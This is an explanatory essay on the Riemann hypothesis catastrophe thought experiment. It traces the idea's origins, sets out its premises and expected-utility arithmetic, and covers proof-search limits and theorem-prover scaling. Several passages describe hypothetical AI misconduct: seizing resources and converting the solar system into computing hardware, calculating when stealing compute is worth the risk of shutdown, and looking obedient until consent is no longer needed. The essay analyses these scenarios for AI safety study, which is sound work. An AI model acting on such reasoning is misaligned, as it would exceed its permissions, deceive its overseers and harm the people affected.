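# Compute-hungry intellectual goals and the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

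## The thought experiment and the argument behind it

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. Someone asks a very capable AI system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. More computing power would make success more likely, so the system builds bigger and bigger computers. It eventually turns the Earth, or in some versions the whole solar system, into computing hardware, and the people who wanted the proof die, although no one intended any harm. Writers on AI safety use the example to argue that an innocent goal can lead to disaster because of the resources an AI gathers to pursue it.

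The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeta function, which for a number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where its value is zero. It is zero at every negative even number, and those zeros are well understood. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line in the complex plane. The positions of the zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their average density. If the hypothesis holds, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by little more than the square root of x. A single one of these other zeros off the line would refute the hypothesis, but no finite list of zeros on the line can prove it. For 167 years, until an AI-assisted proof in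 November 2026, nobody knew how much work an answer would take, which made the hypothesis a good example for the thought experiment.

*Compute* is the amount of computation available or used, measured in operations, processor time or, for language models, tokens (the word fragments they read and write). *Computronium* is matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Nobody can make it today, but physics gives a rough idea of what a solar system's worth might do. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at room temperature the Sun's power output would be enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits every second.

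The argument also uses some terms from decision theory. An agent's *final goal* is what it pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is one it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. For example, a mathematician may want a quiet office only because it helps her work on a proof. The *expected utility* of a course of action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A *maximizer* is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

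### Where the scenario comes from

The idea is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. In one sentence of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report that Minsky once suggested that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis might seize all of the Earth's resources to build stronger supercomputers. They give no date for the remark. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also credits Minsky, but his source is the textbook's 2010 edition. LessWrong's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* (2020) qualifies the attribution with "possibly".

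No first-hand record of the Riemann remark has been found, either in Minsky's own writing or from anyone who heard him make it, though one may still turn up. The closest is a recollection by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, in a historical note to the technical report *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). Drexler recalls that in about 1990 Minsky told him a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers. Minsky also remarked that for infants, learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. Together, these examples explain the idea better than the Riemann example does, because they show that a subgoal can be vastly larger than the goal it serves. The account rests on one man's memory after 25 years, but it places the core of the argument with Minsky well before the written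 versions. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) again dates their talks on AI safety to around 1990.

In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned more broadly that the more freedom people give a machine to choose its methods, the more they risk learning too late that it has misread their goals. He cited the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the monkey's paw. He thought the worst danger would come from goal-achieving programs that learn to increase their own powers, since a small design error could then put the machine's goals ahead of ours. The epilogue does not mention the Riemann hypothesis.

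The scenario appears under its present name in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky's book-length design for a benevolent AI. In this version, the system turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky used the example to explain why a well-designed system would avoid this outcome. He called the error a "subgoal stomp", in which a step towards a goal defeats the goal itself, and compared it to putting on shoes before socks. In his design, the proof would matter only because a person had asked for it, so destroying the solar system would destroy what the proof was meant to serve, including that person.

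Yudkowsky saw two ways for it to happen anyway. First, the system might be shortsighted, because it spends too little computation on working out the consequences of its plan or lacks the knowledge to see them. For this he proposed an alarm that needs little computation. The system checks how many grams of matter an action would affect, and a large number triggers a much longer look at the consequences. He added that a system clever enough to rebuild the solar system is clever enough to notice that people live there, and that engineers would see plenty of small blunders like this in the laboratory before they saw a big one. Second, the designers might make the proof the system's final goal, perhaps its only one. He wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", because it strips away the background that makes the request sensible, which is that somebody wants to hear the answer but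 nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people for it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from this second case, supposing an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis. The AI converts the solar system into computronium, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Bostrom calls this *infrastructure profusion*, a failure in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and so destroys humanity's prospects. He separates it from *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI fulfills the letter of a goal in a way its makers never wanted, for instance by paralyzing people's faces into permanent smiles. In the Riemann case the makers get the correct, harmless proof they asked for, and all the damage comes from building the hardware used to find it.

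The scale of the destruction varies between versions, but it matters much less than whether the proof is the system's only goal. Yudkowsky thinks the proof should be one request within a larger set of concerns, and he treats the disaster as a sign of bad design. In Bostrom's version, the proof is the only thing the system values. He thinks this mistake is easy to make, because simple goals are far easier to write into a machine than human goals. The sentence in Russell and Norvig fits either reading.

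### Why a theorem would lead to a land grab

Bostrom's step from evaluating the Riemann hypothesis to converting the solar system into computing hardware applies a general thesis called *instrumental convergence*. The thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, because some things are useful for almost any goal. In an early statement of it, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Yudkowsky had already described "convergent subgoals" in 2001, and his main example was acquiring effectiveness.

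Bostrom's thesis is that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to fill in tax returns, for example, but no urge to do so.

Bostrom extends the thesis even to agents with modest aims. An agent that cared only about one small region of space could still use the rest of the cosmos to build computers that calculate the best arrangement of that region. He also attaches conditions that people retelling the Riemann story tend to leave out. An agent with no easy way of getting resources may do better not to seek more. Competitors may already hold what it would need. Extra thinking power is also not always worth the resources it uses. Bostrom mentions the larva of the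 sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and then digests part of its own brain. Computer scientists have since proved versions of the thesis for certain formal models.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument for the catastrophe has five premises:

1. The proof is the system's only final goal.
2. More compute raises the system's chance of finding the proof.
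3. Nothing in the goal ends the demand for compute or counts the harm done in meeting it.
4. The system is able to get more compute.
5. Getting more compute serves the goal better than working with what the system already has.

If all five premises are true, a maximizer seeks more compute, and it keeps doing so for as long as they stay true. A premise may hold for the first extra rack of servers but fail long before the system starts turning mountains into computers. For a catastrophe, all five must remain true until the system reaches the scale of a planet.

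Bostrom supports the later premises with assumptions about superintelligence, by which he means an intellect far beyond the human level. For the third premise, he argues that a system has no reason to stop unless its motivation is of a special kind or its goal penalizes plans with very wide effects. For the fourth, he supposes that the first superintelligence may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to override all opposition. For the fifth, he expects resources to become far easier to acquire once an agent can launch a self-reproducing space probe. One successful probe would be enough to start all later expansion, so even a marginal use for the extra matter would justify the launch.

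Ordinary facts about a task can undermine the fifth premise more easily than the others. In *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a post on this part of Bostrom's book for her online reading group, Katja Grace points out that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill both make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive than direct work on the problem. An agent could also improve its algorithms instead of seizing more hardware. Bostrom himself lists better algorithms among the things a software agent would want, because they let it think faster on the same hardware. Looking for a better idea, a mathematician's usual response to a hard problem, is a way of improving the algorithm.

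### What extra compute is worth

One line of arithmetic connects the premises:

gain from extra compute = V × (p₁ − p₀) − K

V is the value that the goal assigns to a proof, p₀ is the chance of success with the present compute, and p₁ is the chance with more. K is the loss from getting the extra compute, including only losses that count under the goal. If V is 100 and the chance rises from 60 to 61 percent, the extra compute is worth 1 unit before subtracting K. If the chance rises by only one part in a billion, the gain is still positive, so a maximizer gets the extra compute if K is zero.

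When the goal is only a proof, human deaths do not enter K. Time doesn't either if the goal has no deadline, so a century of construction work adds nothing to K. If the goal gives even moderate weight to human life, the sum changes sign, because a one-point rise in the chance of a theorem is then weighed against eight billion deaths. That weight is what Yudkowsky meant by the lost background of the request, expressed as a number.

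With a single final goal, the formula simplifies further. Electricity, wear on the machines and the danger of a shutdown matter to such a system only insofar as they make a proof less likely, so we can drop V and compare probabilities. Suppose a system has a 60 percent chance of finding a proof on its existing computers. It would have a 90 percent chance on a much larger set, but it can get that set only by theft, and if the theft fails, its operators will switch it off permanently. Theft is the better plan if 90 percent times the chance that the theft succeeds is more than 60 percent, so that chance must be above two in three. Now suppose the existing computers already give a 99.9 percent chance of a proof and the larger set would give 99.99 percent. Theft is then worthwhile only if its risk of failure is below about 9 in 10,000. The better a system's prospects are with its existing hardware,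 the less risk it has reason to take to get more.

That result holds only if acquiring resources is risky for the system. When acquisition carries no risk, as with an AI that nobody can stop, a system that is 99.99 percent confident has as clear a reason to expand as one that is 60 percent confident. In Bostrom's version, premise 4 gives the AI a decisive strategic advantage, which provides the means to expand and also removes the risk that would otherwise hold it back.

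### Matter as means, matter as product

The paperclip maximizer, a better-known relative of this example, first appeared in 2003 in a mailing-list post and in a paper by Bostrom. In it, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paperclips and paperclip factories. The two stories reach the same ending in different ways, but introductions to AI risk often tell them together to illustrate the same point.

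An agent that values paperclips by their number always gains from more matter, because steel for one more clip adds the same value whether the agent has made ten clips or ten trillion. A proof, by contrast, is worth V only once, so more matter can help only by raising the probability of finding it, which cannot exceed 1. A system with a 60 percent chance of success can gain at most 0.4 × V from all the compute in the universe, and a system at 99.9 percent can gain at most 0.001 × V.

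Whether the Riemann system keeps seeking more compute therefore depends on premise 2, which is a claim about mathematics and search rather than about goals. A weak form of the premise is close to trivial, because a system can always leave spare hardware idle, so having more never lowers the chance of a proof, setting aside what it took to acquire it. The catastrophe requires the stronger claim that more compute always raises the chance by some amount, even long after the system has used all the compute in the world's ordinary data centers. The paperclip scenario doesn't depend on a comparable claim.

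Bostrom brings the two examples closer together with a variant in which the AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI then uses extra matter to build equipment that makes it more certain of its count, rather than to make more paperclips. Like the AI working on the Riemann hypothesis, it needs more compute to keep making progress on its goal.

### Would it not know what was meant?

A system able to rebuild the solar system surely understands that a person who asks for a proof does not want to die for it. This is an obvious objection to the premise that the proof is the system's only final goal. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* made the point well with the example of a machine told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter saw no reason to believe that a machine unable to understand the second half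 of that order would understand the first.

Bostrom replies that the system may understand the whole order and not care. Its final goal is whatever its programmers wrote into it, even if they meant to write something else. Knowing what they meant could be useful to the system, for example in helping it look obedient until it no longer needs anyone's consent, but would not give it a new final goal. This reply rests on Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

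The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Grace quotes as a critic in *Superintelligence 12*, accepts part of this argument. He writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something. But he objects that prophets of doom ascribe to machines a lust for power that evolution gave to certain male primates. This objection doesn't apply to the Riemann scenario, because the system in it has no such lust and would leave people alone if it had no use for their atoms or their planet.

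The reply is therefore logically sound, since a system can know what people want without caring about it. It is weaker as a prediction about real systems, because it assumes that the system did not use its understanding to interpret the goal it was given. That was a natural assumption in 2014, when one could picture programmers coding a final goal into a machine that did not yet know any English. Language models are built in the opposite order. Developers first train a model to predict enormous quantities of text, from which it learns what people usually mean and what they mind. They then train it to act on instructions, rewarding responses that do what the user intended. Such a model treats the words "prove the Riemann hypothesis" as a request and interprets them using what it learned in both stages. If the training has worked, the proof is a subgoal of serving the person who asked, much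 as Yudkowsky wanted.

Drexler recounts that when he spoke at the AI company DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg observed that the classic scenarios assume superintelligence without common sense. Drexler proposed that a planning system could consult a second model that predicts what people would think of a proposed action, including whether they would broadly agree that it was bad. He thought such predictors would almost certainly exist before very advanced AI did, if only because advertisers and politicians want them too. But he made an exception for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. He said "there are some nasty scenarios" if a money-maximizing learner is let loose on the internet without checks.

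That exception matters especially for mathematics. Today's language models do not acquire a single-minded goal when someone types a request, and I would not rest premise 1 on the literal picture in which they do.

Developers can train a model to prove theorems with an automatic reward, in which a proof checker gives the model one point for a valid proof and zero otherwise. Like the goal in premise 1, this reward ignores the electricity used, the neighbors and the person who wanted the theorem. Training on a reward doesn't necessarily make it the model's final goal, and the model may become good at proofs without caring about them. Developers have no reliable way to tell whether a model has adopted the goal or only learned the skill.

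## Why a search for a proof has no ceiling known in advance

Premise 2 of the argument is that more compute raises the system's chance of finding a proof. The simplest way to test this is to consider a search that uses only compute. It writes out every possible proof, shortest first, and checks each one until one works. No mathematician works this way, but the method shows what raw computation can achieve and why nobody can work out beforehand how much will be enough.

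### Listing every possible proof

A formal proof is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can therefore check it without any grasp of the subject. *Lean* is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. With a checker like this, the search has four steps:

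1. Choose the axioms, usually those of ZFC, the version of set theory on which most modern mathematics rests, and write the target statement in a formal language.
2. Start with texts one symbol long.
3. Write out every text of the current length and check whether it is a valid proof of the target.
4. If one is, stop. Otherwise add one symbol to the length and return to step 3.

The target has to be exactly right, because the search stops at a proof of whatever the target literally states. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that Loeffler's first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude the point s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean's conventions assign an arbitrary one. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false, and a search for its proof would never have ended. The value turned out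 to be about −0.98, so the omission did no harm.

Only finitely many texts come before any given text on the list. The search therefore reaches the shortest proof after a finite number of steps if a proof exists, and runs forever if none does. An observer cannot tell from the run which case it is, because a trillion failures would occur both if the shortest proof were slightly longer than the texts tried so far and if there were no proof.

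### Why no formula gives the length

No general method exists for calculating the greatest length that a statement's shortest proof could have. So a cautious system that wants to obtain only the hardware its search could need has no general way to calculate that amount in advance.

If there were a formula f, which a computer could evaluate, such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols, a computer could recognize unprovable statements. It would calculate f(n) and check every text up to that length. If none of them was a proof, the statement would be unprovable. The same procedure could determine whether any program P stops, by checking whether the statement "program P eventually stops" is provable. If P does stop, a complete record of its run proves it. If P never stops, there is no proof that it does, as long as the axioms do not prove false statements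 about programs. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether every program stops, so the formula f cannot exist.

For any computable limit on proof length based on a statement's length n, such as 2ⁿ or a tower of a thousand exponentials, some theorems have no proof within the limit. But this result concerns all statements taken together and implies nothing about how hard any particular one is to prove. A single theorem has a shortest proof of some definite length, which may be modest. The Riemann hypothesis could have had a two-page proof without contradicting Turing's result.

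Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also shows that if ZFC is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof in ZFC. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with an unlimited tape and a finite table of instructions, grouped into states. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents one with 7,910 states that presumably runs forever, although ZFC cannot prove that it does, assuming that a somewhat stronger set theory is consistent. A search through ZFC proofs for one showing that this machine runs forever would fail on any hardware. Mathematicians can sometimes show that a statement has neither a proof nor a disproof, which gives a reason to stop looking, but no method does so in every case.

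### Proving, deciding and becoming more confident

Someone who asks an AI about the Riemann hypothesis might want any of three things, and the value of extra compute differs for each. An agent trying to *prove* the hypothesis can succeed only if a proof exists. If the hypothesis is false, no amount of hardware will help. An agent trying to *decide* it can also succeed by finding a refutation. Bostrom's AI is of this kind, since its final goal is to evaluate the hypothesis. It can search for a proof and a counterexample in parallel, using about twice the compute of whichever search succeeds. An agent trying to become *more confident* in the hypothesis makes progress with each piece of favorable evidence and may never reach a natural end.

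For the Riemann hypothesis, the difference between proving and deciding is unusually clear, because a finite calculation would have exposed a false hypothesis. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about ordinary whole numbers. For every n above 5,040, it requires that

σ(n) < e^γ × n × log log n

Here σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors, the logarithms are natural, and e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 5,040, the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237, so the inequality fails. This is why the condition starts just above that number. For n = 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,878, so the inequality holds. A computer could test one number after another in this way. If the hypothesis were false, the computer would eventually reach a number that breaks the inequality, and anyone could check the arithmetic.

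A very small program is enough for a search of this kind. Yedidia and Aaronson built a Turing machine with 5,372 states that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In *Three announcements*, Aaronson reported a 744-state version that he built with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear. The collaborative project bbchallenge, which studies small Turing machines, lists still smaller versions in *Cryptids*, including one with 120 states from September 2026 and one with 95 from Google DeepMind a month later.

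Many statements lack this property. For example, no single calculation can refute the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and no finite list of such pairs can confirm it.

The property also limits how the Riemann hypothesis could have been undecidable. If the hypothesis were false, it would have had a counterexample, and the calculation exhibiting that counterexample would have been a disproof. So if ZFC could neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis, the hypothesis would have to be true. A proof that ZFC cannot disprove it would therefore have proved it. An agent trying to decide the hypothesis could search forever only if it was true and the agent's axioms could not prove it.

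### A finite ceiling that nobody could use

The 744-state machine also gives a precise sense in which the compute needed to decide the hypothesis has a limit. Finitely many 744-state Turing machines eventually stop when started on a blank tape, so one of them runs the longest. Its number of steps is the *busy beaver* number BB(744). *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (Stérin and Woods, 2021) points out that knowing this number would be enough to decide the hypothesis. If the Riemann machine were still running after BB(744) + 1 steps, it would never stop, and the hypothesis would be true.

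That is a finite amount of computation, but it is far more than any physical computer could do. BB(5) is 47,176,870, and Yedidia and Aaronson cite a lower bound for BB(7) of 10^(10^(10^(10^7))). The sequence eventually grows faster than any formula that a computer can evaluate, for the same reason that no such formula limits the length of proofs. Finding an upper limit for BB(k) is no easier than finding its exact value. Aaronson explains in the comments under his post that anyone with an upper limit could run every k-state machine for that many steps and find the exact value from those that had stopped. Finding the ceiling for 744 states would therefore require settling the Riemann hypothesis and every other question that a machine of that size can encode.

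A proof avoids all of this. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the formal statement and the proof are correct. The hypothesis is true, so the 744-state machine runs forever, which running it for any number of steps could not have established. Aaronson had remarked ten years earlier that after a proof, a machine with a single state would encode the hypothesis just as well, because it too would run forever.

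### Twelve trillion zeros

Mathematicians collected numerical evidence for more than a century before the proof. The survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the milestones. Jørgen Gram calculated 15 zeros of the zeta function in 1903. In 1950 Turing checked 1,104 on the Manchester Mark 1, one of the first stored-program computers, and by 1986 the count had reached 1.5 billion.

Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12*, carried out the largest check with rigorous control of rounding errors. They used a rescaled version of the zeta function that takes only real values on the critical line, the vertical line where the zeros should lie. If this function has opposite signs at two sample points, there must be a zero between them. A method that goes back to Turing then gives the total number of zeros up to a certain height, on or off the line. If the sign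 changes account for the whole total, no zero in that range lies off the line. The check showed that all 12,363,153,437,138 zeros up to a height of just over 3 trillion lie on the line. It took about 7.5 million core-hours, or some 850 years on a single core. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are distinct* (October 2026) still gave 3 trillion as the verified height.

No calculation like this could have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and any finite number is zero percent of them. Theoretical arguments had already covered a larger share before Alpöge's result. The October paper proves that more than 67 percent of all the zeros lie on the line.

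Long runs of favorable cases have misled people about primes before. The standard estimate for the number of primes below x, written li(x), is too high for every x that anyone has tested. Platt and Trudgian cite a verification up to 10¹⁹, along with J. E. Littlewood's proof that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often. The first switch probably happens near 10³¹⁶, which is too large for a direct count ever to reach.

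The zeta function is a similar case, because the typical size of its fluctuations on the critical line depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the height. That quantity was about 1.4 at the top of Gram's range and is about 3.4 at the top of Platt and Trudgian's. Doubling it again would mean checking zeros up to a height of about 10³⁵⁸. An agent that wanted only more confidence would therefore gain less and less of it from each extra computer.

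Extending a numerical check of the hypothesis would still produce useful results. Platt and Trudgian's check gave exact error limits for counts of primes up to about 2 × 10²⁵, and it lowered the known upper limit for a related constant from 0.22 to 0.2. Lowering that limit below 0.19 would have required checking zeros to a little above 10¹³. Extending a numerical check is therefore a good example of an *open-ended objective*, one on which more compute can always be expected to bring some further gain. An AI told to "gather as much evidence as possible for the Riemann hypothesis" would have been a better example for the thought experiment than one told to prove it.

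### Two beliefs about difficulty

An agent that wants a proof cannot calculate how much compute it needs, so it has to act on an estimate. Two simple estimates show how much this matters.

Suppose an agent is sure that a proof exists and thinks the compute needed to find it is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from 10²⁵ to 10⁷⁵ operations. That range spans 50 factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 percentage points to the agent's chance of success. If the agent instead assigned a 20 percent chance to there being no proof, each tenfold increase would still add 1.6 points.

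The return per operation falls steeply, because the last tenfold increase uses nine-tenths of all the compute and adds the same 2 percentage points to the chance of success as every earlier one. But failure does not discourage this agent. Once it has reached 10⁶⁵ operations without a proof, it has ruled out 40 of the 50 possible orders of magnitude, so the next tenfold increase has a 10 percent chance of success, compared with 2 percent for the first.

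Now suppose another agent thinks that success arrives at a constant rate per unit of compute, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying each second. If a proof takes m units on average, the chance of still having none after using C units is e^(−C/m). This is 37 percent when C equals m and about 1 in 22,000 when C is ten times m. As estimated at the outset, using all the remaining compute in the universe beyond that point would add less than 0.005 percentage points to the agent's chance of success.

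The following table compares the two agents, with an average requirement of 10³⁰ operations for the one that believes in a constant rate.

| Operations spent | Chance of success, all orders of magnitude equally likely | Chance of success, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 8% | 9.5% |
| 10³⁰ | 10% | 63% |
| 10³¹ | 12% | 99.995% |
| 10⁵⁴ | 58% | practically 100% |

At 10²⁹ operations, the two agents rate their chances of finding a proof almost equally. One needs a hundred times more compute to be nearly certain of a proof. The other would still have a 42 percent chance of failure after 10⁵⁴ operations, roughly the number the Sun's total output could power in three months if each operation used the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. Although the agents have the same goal and hardware, only the second has much reason to want the solar system's resources.

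The constant-rate agent has a ceiling only while it trusts its estimate. Suppose it sees a 1 percent chance that the problem is far harder than it thinks. If it then uses ten times the expected compute and finds nothing, it should conclude with more than 99 percent confidence that its estimate was wrong, because a 1 percent possibility is much likelier than a 1-in-22,000 run of bad luck. It would then be in much the same position as the agent with no idea of the difficulty. A system that wants only modest compute at first can therefore want more after repeated failure, so its early behavior may be a poor guide to what it does later.

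For the Riemann hypothesis, 167 years of failed attempts gave little basis for choosing between these estimates. AI systems running in 2026 turned out to be enough, but that single outcome does not establish the odds for the next theorem.

### How little brute force can reach

Both estimates assume that some method turns compute into proofs. Enumeration hardly does so for proofs of a realistic length. If proofs are written in binary, there are 2ᴸ candidates of length L, so each extra bit doubles the work. Since 10²⁰ is about 2⁶⁶, a computer with 10²⁰ times more hardware can search proofs only about 66 bits longer in the same time, which is about eight keyboard characters at eight bits each.

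Even with the resources of the solar system, a system could enumerate only very short texts. If checking a candidate took one operation, which is impossibly generous, 10⁵⁴ operations would cover every text of up to about 179 bits, or 22 characters. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a group at Anthropic cut it to about 76,000 lines within five days. There may be a much shorter proof, but a system would need a reason to expect one of about 20 characters before dismantling a planet to search for it.

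A sensible enumeration would skip ungrammatical texts and consider only legal steps. This helps, but the number of steps added to the search still grows only with the logarithm of the increase in hardware. If ten legal steps are available at every point, 10²⁰ times more hardware extends the search by 20 steps.

A cleverer search enumerates programs instead of proofs. In 1973 Leonid Levin described one that runs all possible programs at once and halves a program's share of the time for each extra symbol in its code. If a program of L symbols finds a proof in t steps, Levin's search finds one in roughly 2ᴸ × t steps. An extra 66 symbols help much more here than in a search through proofs, because they might contain a new trick that shortens the search for very long proofs. But the programs that find hard proofs today are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and a blind search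 would not find one of those either.

### What guidance is worth

Mathematicians and theorem-proving models get much further because they try likely steps first. For example, suppose a proof has 100 steps, a model picks a correct next step 90 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9 to the power of 100, so the model needs about 38,000 attempts on average. At 95 percent accuracy per step it needs about 170, and at 99 percent fewer than three. Raising the accuracy from 90 to 95 percent shortens the search as much as using a computer about 220 times faster.

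Breaking a problem into parts can help even more. With 90 percent accuracy per step, a proof of 1,000 steps would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. If someone divides it into ten lemmas, intermediate results of 100 steps each that Lean can check separately, each lemma takes about 38,000 attempts, and the whole proof takes about 380,000 short ones. Making up the difference without the lemmas would take more hardware than the solar system could supply. Finding the right lemmas is the hard part, and discoveries of this kind are most of what mathematicians mean by ideas.

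Real calculations show the same advantage on a smaller scale. Platt and Trudgian compare how much of the critical line three large projects checked per hour of processor time, adjusted for clock speed. Sebastian Wedeniwski's project, which used an older formula for each point, covered a length of about 3,800. Xavier Gourdon's used an algorithm that evaluates many points together and covered about 80 million, roughly 21,000 times as much, although Gourdon also saved time by using ordinary arithmetic without rigorous error limits. Platt and Trudgian kept the rigorous limits, used a similarly fast algorithm and covered 110,000, about 29 times as much as Wedeniwski.

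### How success grows with compute in practice

Researchers usually measure theorem provers by giving a model a set number of independent attempts at each problem and counting the problems on which at least one attempt passes the checker. A common test, MiniF2F, has 244 formal problems at about the level of school mathematics competitions. The 2025 model Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1 percent of them with 32 attempts per problem and 92.2 percent with 8,192, a gain of ten problems for 256 times as many attempts.

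*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports solving 93.03 percent of problems with 2,048 attempts, each of up to 30,000 tokens. Its model solved two more problems than Goedel-Prover-V2 did, with a quarter of the attempts. The improvement came from better training, without the model correcting its own failed proofs.

The difference is much larger on PutnamBench, a set of formal problems from a university competition. Self-play Theorem Prover solved 8 problems there with 3,200 attempts each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 later solved 47 with 1,024, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with 184. All three results came within a few months in 2025.

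An attempt is a poor unit of compute, however. DeepSeek's model is about 20 times the size of Goedel-Prover-V2, and in its PutnamBench run Goedel-Prover-V2 could use the checker's error messages to repair a failed proof within one attempt. *h1* (2026) finds that earlier work very rarely compared provers at equal compute. It recommends measuring the cost per task and changing the model and the *harness* (the software that organizes the search around the model) one at a time. The published numbers show that extra attempts and better models both help, but until more groups follow this advice, they do not reliably show how many extra attempts match a given improvement in the model.

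These measurements also show why the two beliefs about difficulty are compatible. On any one problem, independent attempts follow the constant-rate model almost exactly. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − q)ᴺ. But q varies enormously between problems. Some are solved on the first attempt, while others would need thousands or billions. Across a set of problems, each tenfold increase in attempts therefore solves a few more, much as the agent with no idea of the difficulty would expect.

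Repeated failures on a single problem are little evidence of whether more compute would help. Pythagoras-Prover left 17 of the MiniF2F problems unsolved. After 2,048 failures on a problem, we can be fairly confident that q, the success rate per attempt, is below about 1 in 700. But a problem with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce the same run of failures about four times in five, and a problem that the model could never solve would produce it every time. Ten times more compute would probably produce a proof in the first case but would be useless in the second.

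Better guidance therefore weakens premise 2 but does not remove it, because guidance takes compute too. A system with a planet's worth of hardware would have no reason to list texts when it could train larger models, try out millions of possible lemmas or work on new branches of mathematics that might lead to the proof. As a guide's accuracy at each step approaches 100 percent, the compute needed to find a proof falls toward the compute needed to write it down, but nobody knows how much compute it takes to build a guide that good for a given theorem. A system that expects each increase in hardware to bring new ideas has a reason to keep expanding, while one that thinks it is missing a single insight may do better to think longer with the computers it has.

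## Whether the work stops once there is an answer

Premise 3 is that nothing in the goal ends the demand for compute. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to end it, since the agent would then have nothing left to prove. The goal therefore appears to have a *stopping condition*, a state in which it gives no further reason to act.

The program that lists every possible proof is written to stop once it finds an answer. A maximizer has no such condition and stops only if stopping has the highest expected utility, which Bostrom argues may never happen.

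### The doubt that remains

Bostrom illustrates the argument with an AI that has to produce exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, since it may have miscounted or have false memories of making the clips, so another count always has some value and halting has none. Bostrom grants that the benefit of each new test shrinks steeply. But unlike a person, an agent with a single goal has nothing else to do, so even a tiny benefit is enough reason to keep checking.

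The same reasoning applies to a proof. Suppose a checker has accepted the AI's proof, and the AI still sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is wrong. A second checker misses one error in a thousand and never rejects a sound proof. To be generous to the argument, assume that the AI can repair any error it finds. The gain from a further check is then

gain = V × d × 0.999

where V is the value of a correct proof and d is the doubt before the check. Each check that finds nothing reduces the doubt about a thousandfold. With V at $1 million, the gains are as follows:

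| Further check | Doubt before it | Gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in a million | about $1 |
| Second | 1 in a billion | a tenth of a cent |
| Third | 1 in a trillion | a ten-thousandth of a cent |

All the checks the AI could ever run are worth $1 in total, because only a millionth of V was at stake before the first check. But the gain from another check never reaches zero. The hundredth check has about a 1 in 10³⁰³ chance of finding an error, and an AI that loses nothing by checking would build a computer to run it.

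### What ends the checking

Any fixed cost per check ends this sequence quickly. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged one independent checker taking just under 28 minutes to check the whole exported proof. If a suitable machine rents for $5 an hour, that run costs about $2.30, which is more than the first further check in the table is worth. Raising V makes little difference, because each thousandfold increase justifies only one more check. If the proof were worth $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, the AI would run three further checks and stop.

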